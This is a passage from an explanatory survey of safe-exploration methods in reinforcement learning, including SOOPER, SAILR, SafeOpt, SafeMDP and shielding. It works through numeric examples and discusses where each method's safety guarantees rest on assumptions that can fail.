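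### How SOOPER decides when to switch

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses a known safe policy as a fallback while it explores better ones. The agent's model predicts the next state, with an error bar on each prediction. Any model whose predictions stay within the error bars counts as plausible. Prior knowledge determines the initial set of plausible models, and it can come from recorded data or from a simulator with a bound on its error. The designer trains the fallback to stay within the budget under every model in this set.

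Before each action, the agent estimates what the rest of the run would cost if it took that action and then followed the fallback. Finding the worst plausible model would take too much computation. The agent instead uses its best-guess model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to a constant λ times the size of the error bar. Call the resulting estimate Q(s, a), for action a in state s, and let C be the discounted cost so far. The switching rule is:

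- If C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d, take action a.
- Otherwise, follow the fallback.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and there is no discounting. An action with a pessimistic remaining cost of 5 brings the total to 9, so the agent may take it. An action with a remaining cost of 7 brings the total to 11, so the fallback takes over. The two actions might differ only in how well the agent understands them:

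| Cost so far | Predicted remaining cost | Penalty for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Agent |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | Fallback |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Agent |

The last row could show the second action after more data has narrowed the error bars. The permitted region grows this way without anyone editing a list of allowed actions.

When an action passes the check, the agent can also expect to have a usable fallback at the next step. Suppose the cost so far was 3 one step earlier, and the agent took an action with an estimated remaining cost of 6, with 1 for the action and 5 for the fallback afterwards. The cost so far is now 4, and if the agent's next proposed action fails the check, the fallback can finish the run for about 5 more.

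The rule permits exploration only if the designer accepts some expected harm. With a budget of zero, the agent could never act on its own, because no total is below zero.

### Practising inside the model

The agent develops its own policy in simulated runs of the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. It plans optimistically there, with a bonus for visiting states where the error bars are wide. One part of the bonus is for learning about reward, and another is for expanding the permitted region. Vignola and colleagues note that optimism about reward alone can leave that region too small to contain the best policy.

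A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would bring in the fallback. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. If this estimate is 20 and another route earns 30 without triggering the fallback, ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the other route. The agent then runs its new policy in the real environment with the switching rule on, updates the model and repeats the process.

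When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high in two tasks because the agent got no feedback about triggering the fallback. With the early endings, it triggered the fallback less and less often.

### What the theorems assume

SOOPER comes with two theorems, which share these assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and Gaussian, with an average of zero.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, at rates with known limits.
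- The dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity.
- From the starting states, the fallback stays within the budget under every initially plausible model. From every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The true environment lies within the error bars in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The safety theorem guarantees that, if λ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The regret theorem bounds the agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best safe policy over N episodes, by a multiple of Γ^(7/2) × √N. Here Γ measures how much about N log N observations could reveal about the dynamics. The average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. It shrinks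 because only uncertainty can make the switching rule interrupt a policy that is in fact safe, and uncertainty shrinks with data. The regret theorem also requires the best safe policy to stay strictly under the budget.

The proof of the safety theorem seems to have a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 10, and an action costs nothing but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the fallback will cost 0 or one where it will cost 18. The average is 9, so the action passes the check. If the fallback would cost 18, it takes over and the total is 18, but if it would cost 0, the agent still has its whole budget and may incur a cost of 9 on something else. The average over all runs is then 13.5, which exceeds the budget even though the model is perfect. The proof averages over every state the last action could have led to, but the fallback takes over mainly in the bad ones.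 Wendl and colleagues assume that the fallback, once it has taken over, keeps control until the end of the run, but this does not remove the problem. The gap matters less where chance has little effect on cost.

Both theorems also assume that every episode begins with a reset, so someone has to carry the robot back upstairs. Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single uninterrupted run as an unsolved problem.

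### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main experiment used five simulated tasks: guiding a small robot past obstacles, driving a race car, swinging a pole upright on a cart, and getting a humanoid and a simpler walker to walk. Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policies with the wrong physics, such as different pole lengths or a car model that ignored how tyres grip the ground. The agents then continued learning under the true physics.

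The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, the algorithm from Wagener and colleagues, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods for constrained MDPs that do not guarantee safety during learning. All four started from the same fallback policy. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within the budget.

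In another test, the fallback policy came entirely from 2 million recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and outperformed the other three methods.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that chose its steering and throttle 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres despite delays in its motors and position measurements. Starting from a fallback trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward over five repetitions and stayed within the safety limit throughout. It also stayed within the limit when the fallback came from about ten minutes of recorded driving. The car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit, because collisions counted for less when the car had less kinetic energy.

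A fallback that can do some of the task is more useful than one that only stops. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in an obstacle task and compared a fallback trained on the larger goal with one that only braked. Both kept the agent within the budget, but it learned more slowly with the braking fallback. Agents that used a fallback only for safety and learned the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

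### SAILR and the fallback as a temporary guard

SOOPER checks the expected cost of the whole run, while SAILR compares the proposed action with the fallback's action in the same state. SAILR estimates the probability of a catastrophe if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback, and subtracts the probability if the fallback acts immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the fallback takes over.

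For example, with η at 0.5%, an action with a 3% risk triggers the fallback if the fallback's own risk is 2%. If the robot is already sliding towards the stairs and the fallback has a 90% chance of failing, another action with a 90% risk is permitted, because switching to the fallback would not reduce the risk. The fallback therefore only has to be safe from the starting state.

SAILR is also meant to produce a policy that no longer needs the fallback. In training, each intervention counts as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. Wagener and colleagues prove that, without the fallback, the final policy's probability of catastrophe is at most the estimated risk of running the fallback from the start, plus (σ + η)/(1 − γ), plus ε. The term σ is the largest amount by which the risk estimate can be too low at a single step, and ε is how far the agent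 falls short of the best solution to its training problem.

Small errors can greatly weaken the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, σ + η = 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. At σ + η = 0.01, it adds 1, and the theorem no longer rules out certain catastrophe.

Relying on the fallback can also reduce reward. If the best safe policy would trigger the fallback with probability P, the agent may lose up to 2P/(1 − γ) in reward, plus ε. With γ = 0.99 and P = 10%, the first term is 20, out of a maximum possible total reward of 100. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's theory gives no conditions under which such interventions become rare, and that it limits the loss only for the final policy, not during learning.

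Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in simulation on a point robot and a running robot called the half-cheetah. On the half-cheetah, SAILR broke the safety limits orders of magnitude less often during training than the constrained methods they compared it with. One version, which used a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of the robot's body, caused no violations in training, but the policy it produced was consistently unsafe without the fallback.

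They think the rule probably left some states where every available action triggered the fallback. An agent can then find it worthwhile to collect reward on the way to such a state and accept the penalty at the end. Because the fallback prevents harm while it is in place, a policy can have a clean training record and still be unsafe on its own. SOOPER avoids this particular problem by keeping its switching rule on.

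### When the fallback or the model is wrong

A fallback that is safe at the start of a run can be useless later. Suppose the delivery robot's fallback is to brake, and it is moving towards the stairs at 1 metre per second. The simulator predicts that braking slows it by 2 metres per second every second, and the designer allows for an error of 0.5 in that rate. In the worst plausible case, the robot needs 33 cm to stop, so the switching rule may let it continue until it is 40 cm from the edge. If the floor is polished and the robot slows by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 50 cm and goes over the edge.

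The switching rule handed control to the fallback when it was supposed to, but the designer had underestimated the simulator's error. More data may not correct this, at least in the theory, where the agent only removes models from the plausible set, so the true floor stays outside the set if it starts there.

Overconfidence wrongly permits actions in the same way. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses the disagreement between their predictions as the error bar. The networks may agree on the same wrong prediction, especially if their shared data contains no polished floors. In the earlier example, a predicted cost of 3 and a penalty of 2 gave a total of 9. If the true remaining cost is 7, the agent takes an action whose expected total is 11.

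A fallback can also cause false prohibitions. If the fallback handles the ramp badly, the rule may keep the robot off the ramp even after the robot has learned a safe way down. The regret theorem excludes this by assuming that the fallback incurs no more cost than the best safe policy from any state. The fallback may therefore be mediocre at earning reward but must be excellent at avoiding cost, which is a demanding requirement for a policy from a simulator.

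The experiments test these failures only in part. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the fallbacks had trained without any. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, which they attribute to sufficiently conservative fallbacks. They also tried three fallbacks with different degrees of caution, and all three worked, but each was cautious enough for the error in its simulator. In the pole-swinging task, raising λ made the agent keep to the budget more reliably but reduced its reward. None of these tests used an unsafe fallback or a simulator whose error was larger than declared.

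Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with deliberately biased models. On the point robot, SAILR was still safer and earned more reward than the constrained methods. On the half-cheetah, the policies trained with model-based planning remained safe without the fallback. SAILR had an extra margin in these tests because its cost estimate began to rise before the robot reached the unsafe region.

Allowing for a larger error is safer, but it can make the method impractical. Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, consider the earlier methods too conservative. Their agent samples several possible environments from its model and accepts a policy only if the policy stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. It still needs at least one policy that is safe in every environment that is initially plausible.

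The number of environments required by Vignola and colleagues' formula rises steeply with the declared error of the initial model. For four state variables and a 5% chance that no sample is close to the truth, a declared error of 2 in the theory's units requires at least 9,000 sampled environments, and an error of 4 requires more than 200 trillion. They find that far fewer are enough in practice, but an agent that uses fewer no longer has the formal guarantee.

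## Safe sets specified by an expert

An expert who cannot supply a whole fallback policy may still know a few settings that are safe. A physiotherapist may know a gentle setting for a nerve stimulator, and an engineer may know a speed at which a delivery robot stops well short of the stairs. These known settings form a safe set from which the agent can start. A sandbox in which a company lets a software agent run freely is also a safe set. If the expert also knows how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next, the agent can work outwards, testing only settings that it can show are safe from its earlier results.

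### How one measurement licenses the next

Suppose the robot drives towards the stairs and brakes at a fixed line. Its safety score is how far before the edge it stops, in metres, and must not fall below 0. Let x be how much faster than usual the robot drives, in metres per second. At x = 0 the score is 1, and the expert states that it changes by at most 2 per unit of x. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, L.

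At x = 0.5 the score cannot be lower than 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the robot may try any speed up to 0.5. It tries 0.4 and measures a score of 0.9. The speed would have to rise by at least another 0.9/2 = 0.45 for the score to fall to 0, so the robot may now go up to 0.85.

If the floor is more slippery than the expert thinks and the true limit is 4, the score at x = 0.4 could have been 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6, which is 60 cm past the edge. The robot would have had no warning, because its starting point was safe, its arithmetic was right, and it had only the expert's limit to justify the first test.

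### SafeOpt step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that decides which of the permitted settings an agent should test when measurements are noisy. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For every setting, the model gives an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The original version maximises the same score that it uses to measure safety. For example, a therapist wants a strong muscle response and must avoid settings that give a poor one.

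Each round has five steps:

1. Give every setting a confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Keep only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so that intervals never widen.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if the lower end of the interval at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least the safety threshold.
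3. List the expanders. These are safe settings that would certify at least one new setting if the upper end of their interval turned out to be right.
4. List the possible winners. These are safe settings whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end in the safe set.
5. Test whichever setting on the two lists has the widest interval.

Suppose the robot's interval at x = 0.4 is 0.8 to 1.0, which certifies speeds up to 0.8. At x = 0.7 the interval is 0.2 to 1.2. Its lower end certifies no new speeds, but its upper end would certify speeds up to 1.3. Both settings are expanders, and SafeOpt selects 0.7 over 0.4 because its interval is five times as wide.

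Expanders matter because testing a mediocre setting can show that other settings are safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper confidence bound. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it never tested the low-scoring settings at the boundary of the safe set that would have let it reach better ones.

If the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within a chosen margin of the best one it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall, because SafeOpt will not cross a band of painful stimulator settings if one separates the starting point from a better treatment.

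Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi* and recommended four films that the user had rated above the threshold. An algorithm with no safety rule had recommended a film below the threshold by its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. Across both datasets, SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely. But its model drew on earlier data, including 351 stimulations in the rat study, and comparable data may not exist for a new application.

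### Safe places with no way back

SafeOpt assumes the agent can switch freely between settings. A robot moving through a building cannot do this, and it may enter a room that is harmless in itself but has no way out.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home with probability at least δ whenever someone recalled it. They show that a list of safe states and actions cannot express this, because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. If each crossing of a wet landing carries a 10% risk of a fall, one crossing may be acceptable, but 20 crossings carry an 88% risk of at least one fall.

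A trip can also be unsafe even though a way back exists, because the robot may not know which way to take. Suppose it knows that either the left or the right lift will take it home and the other will strand it, with each equally likely to be the right one. A way back exists in both cases, but any return policy works in only one of them, so the trip is safe only at level 0.5.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps, and measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed. The total was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. A rover with no safety constraint scored only 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater.

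SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combines this idea with SafeOpt. It adds a state to the set of permitted destinations only if the model certifies the state as safe, the agent can reach it in one move from that set, and a path through certified states leads back. The agent must already know where each move leads, but it need not know which moves are safe.

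On a smaller simulated patch of Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. A version that didn't check whether it could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the safety threshold drove over the edge of a crater.

### Keeping a moving system under control

A pendulum held upright by a motor has a continuous range of angles and speeds, and which of these it can recover from depends on the policy. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines the safe set as the region of attraction, the states from which the current policy brings the system back to its goal without leaving the region.

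They identify this region with a Lyapunov function, v, which is like height in a bowl with the goal at the bottom. If every step from every state below a certain height leads downhill, the system stays below that height and eventually reaches the goal. The expert supplies v, an initial policy that works close to the goal, limits on how fast the system's behaviour can change, and a statistical model with reliable error bars.

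The algorithm checks the downhill condition at points on a grid, with a margin for the gaps between them. Suppose v is 1 now and the margin is 0.03, so the worst-case value after the next step must be below 0.97. If the model predicts 0.80, the point passes with an error bar of 0.15, which gives a worst case of 0.95, but fails with an error bar of 0.25, which gives 1.05. The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest certified region, gathers data at uncertain points inside it, and repeats the check with narrower error bars.

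In simulation, this method improved a neural network policy for the pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. It is hard to apply to larger systems because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds that the method relies on someone manually resetting the system at every time step.

### When the expert's numbers are wrong

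SafeOpt also needs the expert to supply B, an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). B is harder to supply than L. The norm grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged, as measured under the chosen model. B helps determine how many standard deviations wide the confidence intervals must be.

The original formula for that width is extremely conservative. The interval extends √β standard deviations to each side, where β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), t is the number of the test, and γ measures how much the agent could learn from t tests. On the tenth test, with δ at 1% and γ at only 1, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations each way, so an agent using it may never certify anything new.

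Programmers have therefore used much smaller multiples, which removes the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations. SafeMDP's Mars experiment also used a fixed β of 2.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run. Except where the multiple was fixed at 2, the versions of SafeOpt used a newer, tighter formula with a permitted failure rate of 1%. The last row shows LoSBO, their proposed fix.

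| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never began exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiple of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
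| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, the fixed multiple led to an unsafe test in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and the low norm limit in 1,338. SafeOpt had a valid L throughout, but the confidence intervals were too narrow, so the lower bounds it used to judge whether nearby points were safe were sometimes above the true score.

SafeOpt's guarantee applies to each function separately, and a user with one robot has only one function. The low limit is therefore unsafe even though its average of 0.86% is within the permitted 1%. It also performed better on average than the correct limit, which left the agent stuck at the start in almost a third of runs, so someone comparing averages would probably choose the low limit.

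The model's length scale, the distance over which results are assumed to stay similar, can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too long, 12.57% of runs included an unsafe test.

Even a careful expert cannot easily avoid these errors. Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to derive a limit on the norm from what engineers know about a system. Without such a method, an engineer cannot tell whether a limit of 20 is cautious or reckless. Trying several values doesn't help, because the trials could be unsafe. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that as long as safety depends on this limit, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

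### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) decides which settings are safe without using the statistical model. After measuring a score y at one setting, it certifies another setting at distance d if y − E − Ld is at least the threshold, where E is the largest possible measurement error. In the robot example, if E is 0.1, a reading of 0.9 at x = 0.4 lets LoSBO certify speeds up to 0.8. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to test, so a poor model can waste tests but doesn't affect safety.

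If L and E are correct, every test is certain to be safe. Engineers are also more likely to know these numbers, because L is a maximum rate of change and E is a maximum sensor error. But if a sensor misreads by more than E, LoSBO can certify a dangerous setting. Suppose the true score at x = 0.4 is 0.3, but the sensor reads 0.9. The robot may then try a speed of 0.8, although the score could reach 0 at a speed of 0.55.

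The experiments didn't test such errors. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from each test function, added 10%, and set E to twice the true noise limit. LoSBO's perfect safety record therefore shows that the method works when the expert is right. They also haven't proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, although it did well in their tests.

Other researchers keep the norm but estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it separately for different regions, so the agent can be less cautious where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, whereas earlier work had guarantees only for the estimate. Both approaches still need assumptions, because measurements from a region where the function changes slowly cannot by themselves rule out an abrupt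 change just outside it.

### Checking a larger set on separate data

An agent can mistake an unsafe extension of its safe set for a safe one if it uses the same data to propose the extension and to check it. Suppose there are 100 possible extensions, all unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe because of noise. The chance that at least one looks safe is 99.4%. If the agent picks one that looks safe and checks it on new data, the chance that it passes again is 5%.

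Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build this second check into safe-set expansion. They look for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The expert supplies an initial set with safe actions for it, and a list of features from which the agent can predict the next state. The procedure is:

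1. The agent explores within the current set and records what happens.
2. From these records, the algorithm computes a proposed set. It starts with everything the designer allows and repeatedly removes states from which it cannot show that the agent would stay inside.
3. A separate process collects new data, which the agent may not use for learning or for proposing sets.
4. The algorithm checks the proposed set once against the new data, and adopts it only if every state passes.

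The guarantee limits the chance that an unsafe set passes, but the chance that an adopted set is unsafe can be higher. Suppose the limit is 5%, 90 of 100 proposals are unsafe, and all 10 safe ones pass. About 4.5 unsafe proposals also pass, so 31% of the adopted sets are unsafe. As with the human reviewer earlier, how much a pass can be trusted depends on the quality of the proposals.

Collecting the new data safely is also a problem. The policy that collects it must not depend on anything the agent has learned, including the current safe set, because the two datasets would then no longer be independent. The policy's safety must therefore come from another source, such as the expert's original set.

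The experiment tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. With DQN, a standard learning algorithm, the method raised the number of completely safe training runs from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With another algorithm, SARSA, the safety results were the same as with DQN, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, probably because the car needs to build up speed near the edge of the safe set.

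Hashimoto and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they do not report how often the second check rejected a proposal. They also set the width of the confidence bounds with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical value, much as earlier programmers did with SafeOpt. All 30 runs were safe, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

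## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is mostly computed before the agent acts, whereas a safe set grows as the agent measures its surroundings. The designer supplies a safety rule and a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety, and a computer works out which actions could break the rule. For the delivery robot, the rule might be that it must never go over the edge of the stairs, and the model might include how far it can slide on each kind of floor. The agent may then try anything the shield does not block, including actions that no one has demonstrated or listed.

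### Computing a shield as a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible. No one knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to explore. The designer supplies two things:

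- The rule is that the tank, which holds 100 litres, must never overflow or run dry. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must also stay that way for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
- The model is that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and while it is closed, none does.

The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A computer then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent, which controls the valve, and the environment, which controls the flow of water within the model's limits. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken.

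The computer solves the game by working backwards from the losing states. It marks a state as dangerous if the environment could force a loss from there whatever the agent did, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. This takes time proportional to the size of the game, according to Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shield then permits exactly the actions that cannot lead to a losing or dangerous state.

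The tank can gain 2 litres in a second if none flows out. A level of 98 litres is therefore dangerous if the valve must stay open for one more second, and a level of 96 is dangerous if it must stay open for two. The shield forbids the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres because doing so could lead to these dangerous levels. It allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres because the level can rise only to 99 before the valve can close again. Similarly, it forbids closing the valve below 4 litres because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen.

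The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Agents with and without the shield both learned the best policy for the tank, but the shielded ones learned it much faster. In another test, a simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything the agent has seen, nothing the agent did after that action would rule out a violation.

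### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so at the top of the stairs the list would leave out "forward". A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, so if the robot chose "forward" there, the shield might make it turn left instead.

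A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. However, the agent may credit a reward to the wrong action. If the robot chooses "forward" but the shield turns it left and it earns a reward, it may credit the reward to "forward". Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out.

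A post-shield can also use more of what the agent has learned by letting it rank several actions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

### Accepting some risk

The game treats every outcome the model allows as if an opponent could choose it. This makes sense for a water tank. But a drone cannot eliminate the risk of colliding with an aircraft that flies erratically, so a shield that allows only actions guaranteed to be safe might block every action.

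A probabilistic shield uses an MDP instead of a game with an opponent. For each action, a computer calculates the risk, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) use a shield that permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a threshold δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the risk of the safest action available.

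If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a 2% risk, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 4%. If the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield permits up to 80%. If some action has no risk, it permits only actions without risk. Setting δ to 1 permits only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 blocks nothing. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it permits the most risk when even the safest action is dangerous. Other shields use a fixed limit, such as 5%, and fall back on the least risky actions when none meets it.

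Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man* and on a simulated warehouse robot. They used models of how the ghosts and the other robots move, which they had learned from observation. In both tests, shielded agents performed better and broke the safety rule less often than unshielded ones.

However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, because small risks add up, as they did with repeated crossings of the wet landing. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can permit a risky action at every step because the agent could always be careful from then on. To prevent this, the shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken.

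Memory alone does not solve the problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a probabilistic shield cannot in general keep every policy safe without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability, each floor has a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the designer accepts a 50% risk. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one floor is safe by this standard, but a policy that takes it on both always falls. The shield has information only about the floor the robot is on, not about what the robot would have done on the other. Permitting both shortcuts would therefore allow the unsafe policy, while blocking either would interfere with a safe one.

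In Heck and colleagues' experiments, a shield that assumed the worst about the path the agent did not take permitted only what an absolute shield would. One that assumed the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third kind starts cautiously and permits more as it processes records of what agents did and where. It stays safe throughout, but may need very many records before it permits much.

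### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold within the model, and may fail in the real system if the model is wrong. Suppose 3 litres a second can flow into the real tank, instead of the model's 2. The shield correctly follows its rule and lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, but the level may then rise by 9 litres before the valve can close, making the tank overflow.

The shield may also stop protecting the tank after such a surprise. Alshiekh and colleagues only require the shield to work in environments that match the model, so they count the game as won if the environment ever does something the model rules out. From then on, every action counts as safe. A designer could instead switch control to a fallback policy when this happens.

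An overly cautious model makes the shield forbid some safe actions. For example, if the inflow never actually exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, but the shield still forbids it. When a designer is unsure of the limits, setting them too wide is safer than setting them too narrow.

Probabilities are harder to get right than limits, because designers usually estimate them from data. Suppose the robot has crossed a wet landing 20 times without falling. The simplest estimate of the chance of a fall, the point estimate, is the number of falls divided by the number of crossings, which is 0. But if the true chance were 16.8%, the robot would have a 2.5% chance of crossing 20 times without a fall. For this reason, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability, runs from 0 to about 17%. A shield with a 5% limit would permit the crossing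 if it used the point estimate, but block it if it used the upper end of the interval.

More data narrows the interval slowly. The upper end drops to 1.8% after 200 crossings without a fall, and below 1% after about 370. A shield also depends on many probabilities. If it uses 100 of them and the designer wants 95% confidence that all 100 intervals are correct, each interval has to be wider, and 20 crossings without a fall then allow for a risk of up to 34%.

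An agent cannot prove that a fall is impossible by crossing safely many times. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that someone has to supply either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. If that minimum is 1%, for example, enough data can show that the agent has probably seen every possible outcome. The agent can then use data instead of the designer's guesses about probabilities, but it still needs the designer's knowledge of what can happen.

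### A shield for every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield that is safe under every model the intervals allow. They again treat the choice of model as a game in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.

The agent starts with a violation budget, the highest probability the designer will accept that it breaks the rule. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to each state it might reach next. The shield permits the action if the average of these new budgets, weighted by the worst plausible probabilities of reaching each state, is no higher than the current budget. Each new budget must also cover the risk the agent could not avoid from that state, so the agent always has a permitted action.

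Suppose the robot has a risk budget of 10% and is about to enter a corridor whose floor has between a 10% and 30% chance of being wet. The robot assigns a budget of 4% to the dry case and 24% to the wet case. The worst-case average is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 24% = 10%, so the shield lets it enter. A shield that used a point estimate of 20% would have let the robot assign 34% to the wet case, because 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%. If the true chance of a wet floor is 30%, the total risk could then reach 13%.

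The budget also avoids the two-floor problem. Heck and colleagues' shields rely on a guess about what the agent would have done elsewhere, but here the agent commits to a budget for each floor before the lift moves. It can assign 100% to one floor and 0% to the other, which averages 50%, and the shield will then permit the shortcut only on the floor with the 100% budget.

If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the chance of breaking the rule within the original budget, during and after training. In the experiments, the intervals were wide enough to give 95% confidence in this. The guarantee can fail if the environment changes after the samples are collected.

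Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields built on point estimates in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shields built on point estimates often missed the required level of safety, though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields always met that level, except with the smallest samples in one version of *Pac-Man*, which left too much uncertainty for any robust shield to do so. Agents with robust shields earned less until the samples were plentiful, when their rewards came close to those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities.

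The pattern fits the theory, but the measurements are coarse. Each configuration ran with three random seeds, and each safety evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation changed the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points. The samples also came from a simulator in which the researchers could try every action in every state. A robot that has to collect them on a real staircase would still have to take a step to learn how dangerous it is.

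### Updating the shield during learning

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent collect the data by exploring under a provisional shield. The shield's model initially contains the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the method updates the probabilities and builds a new shield.

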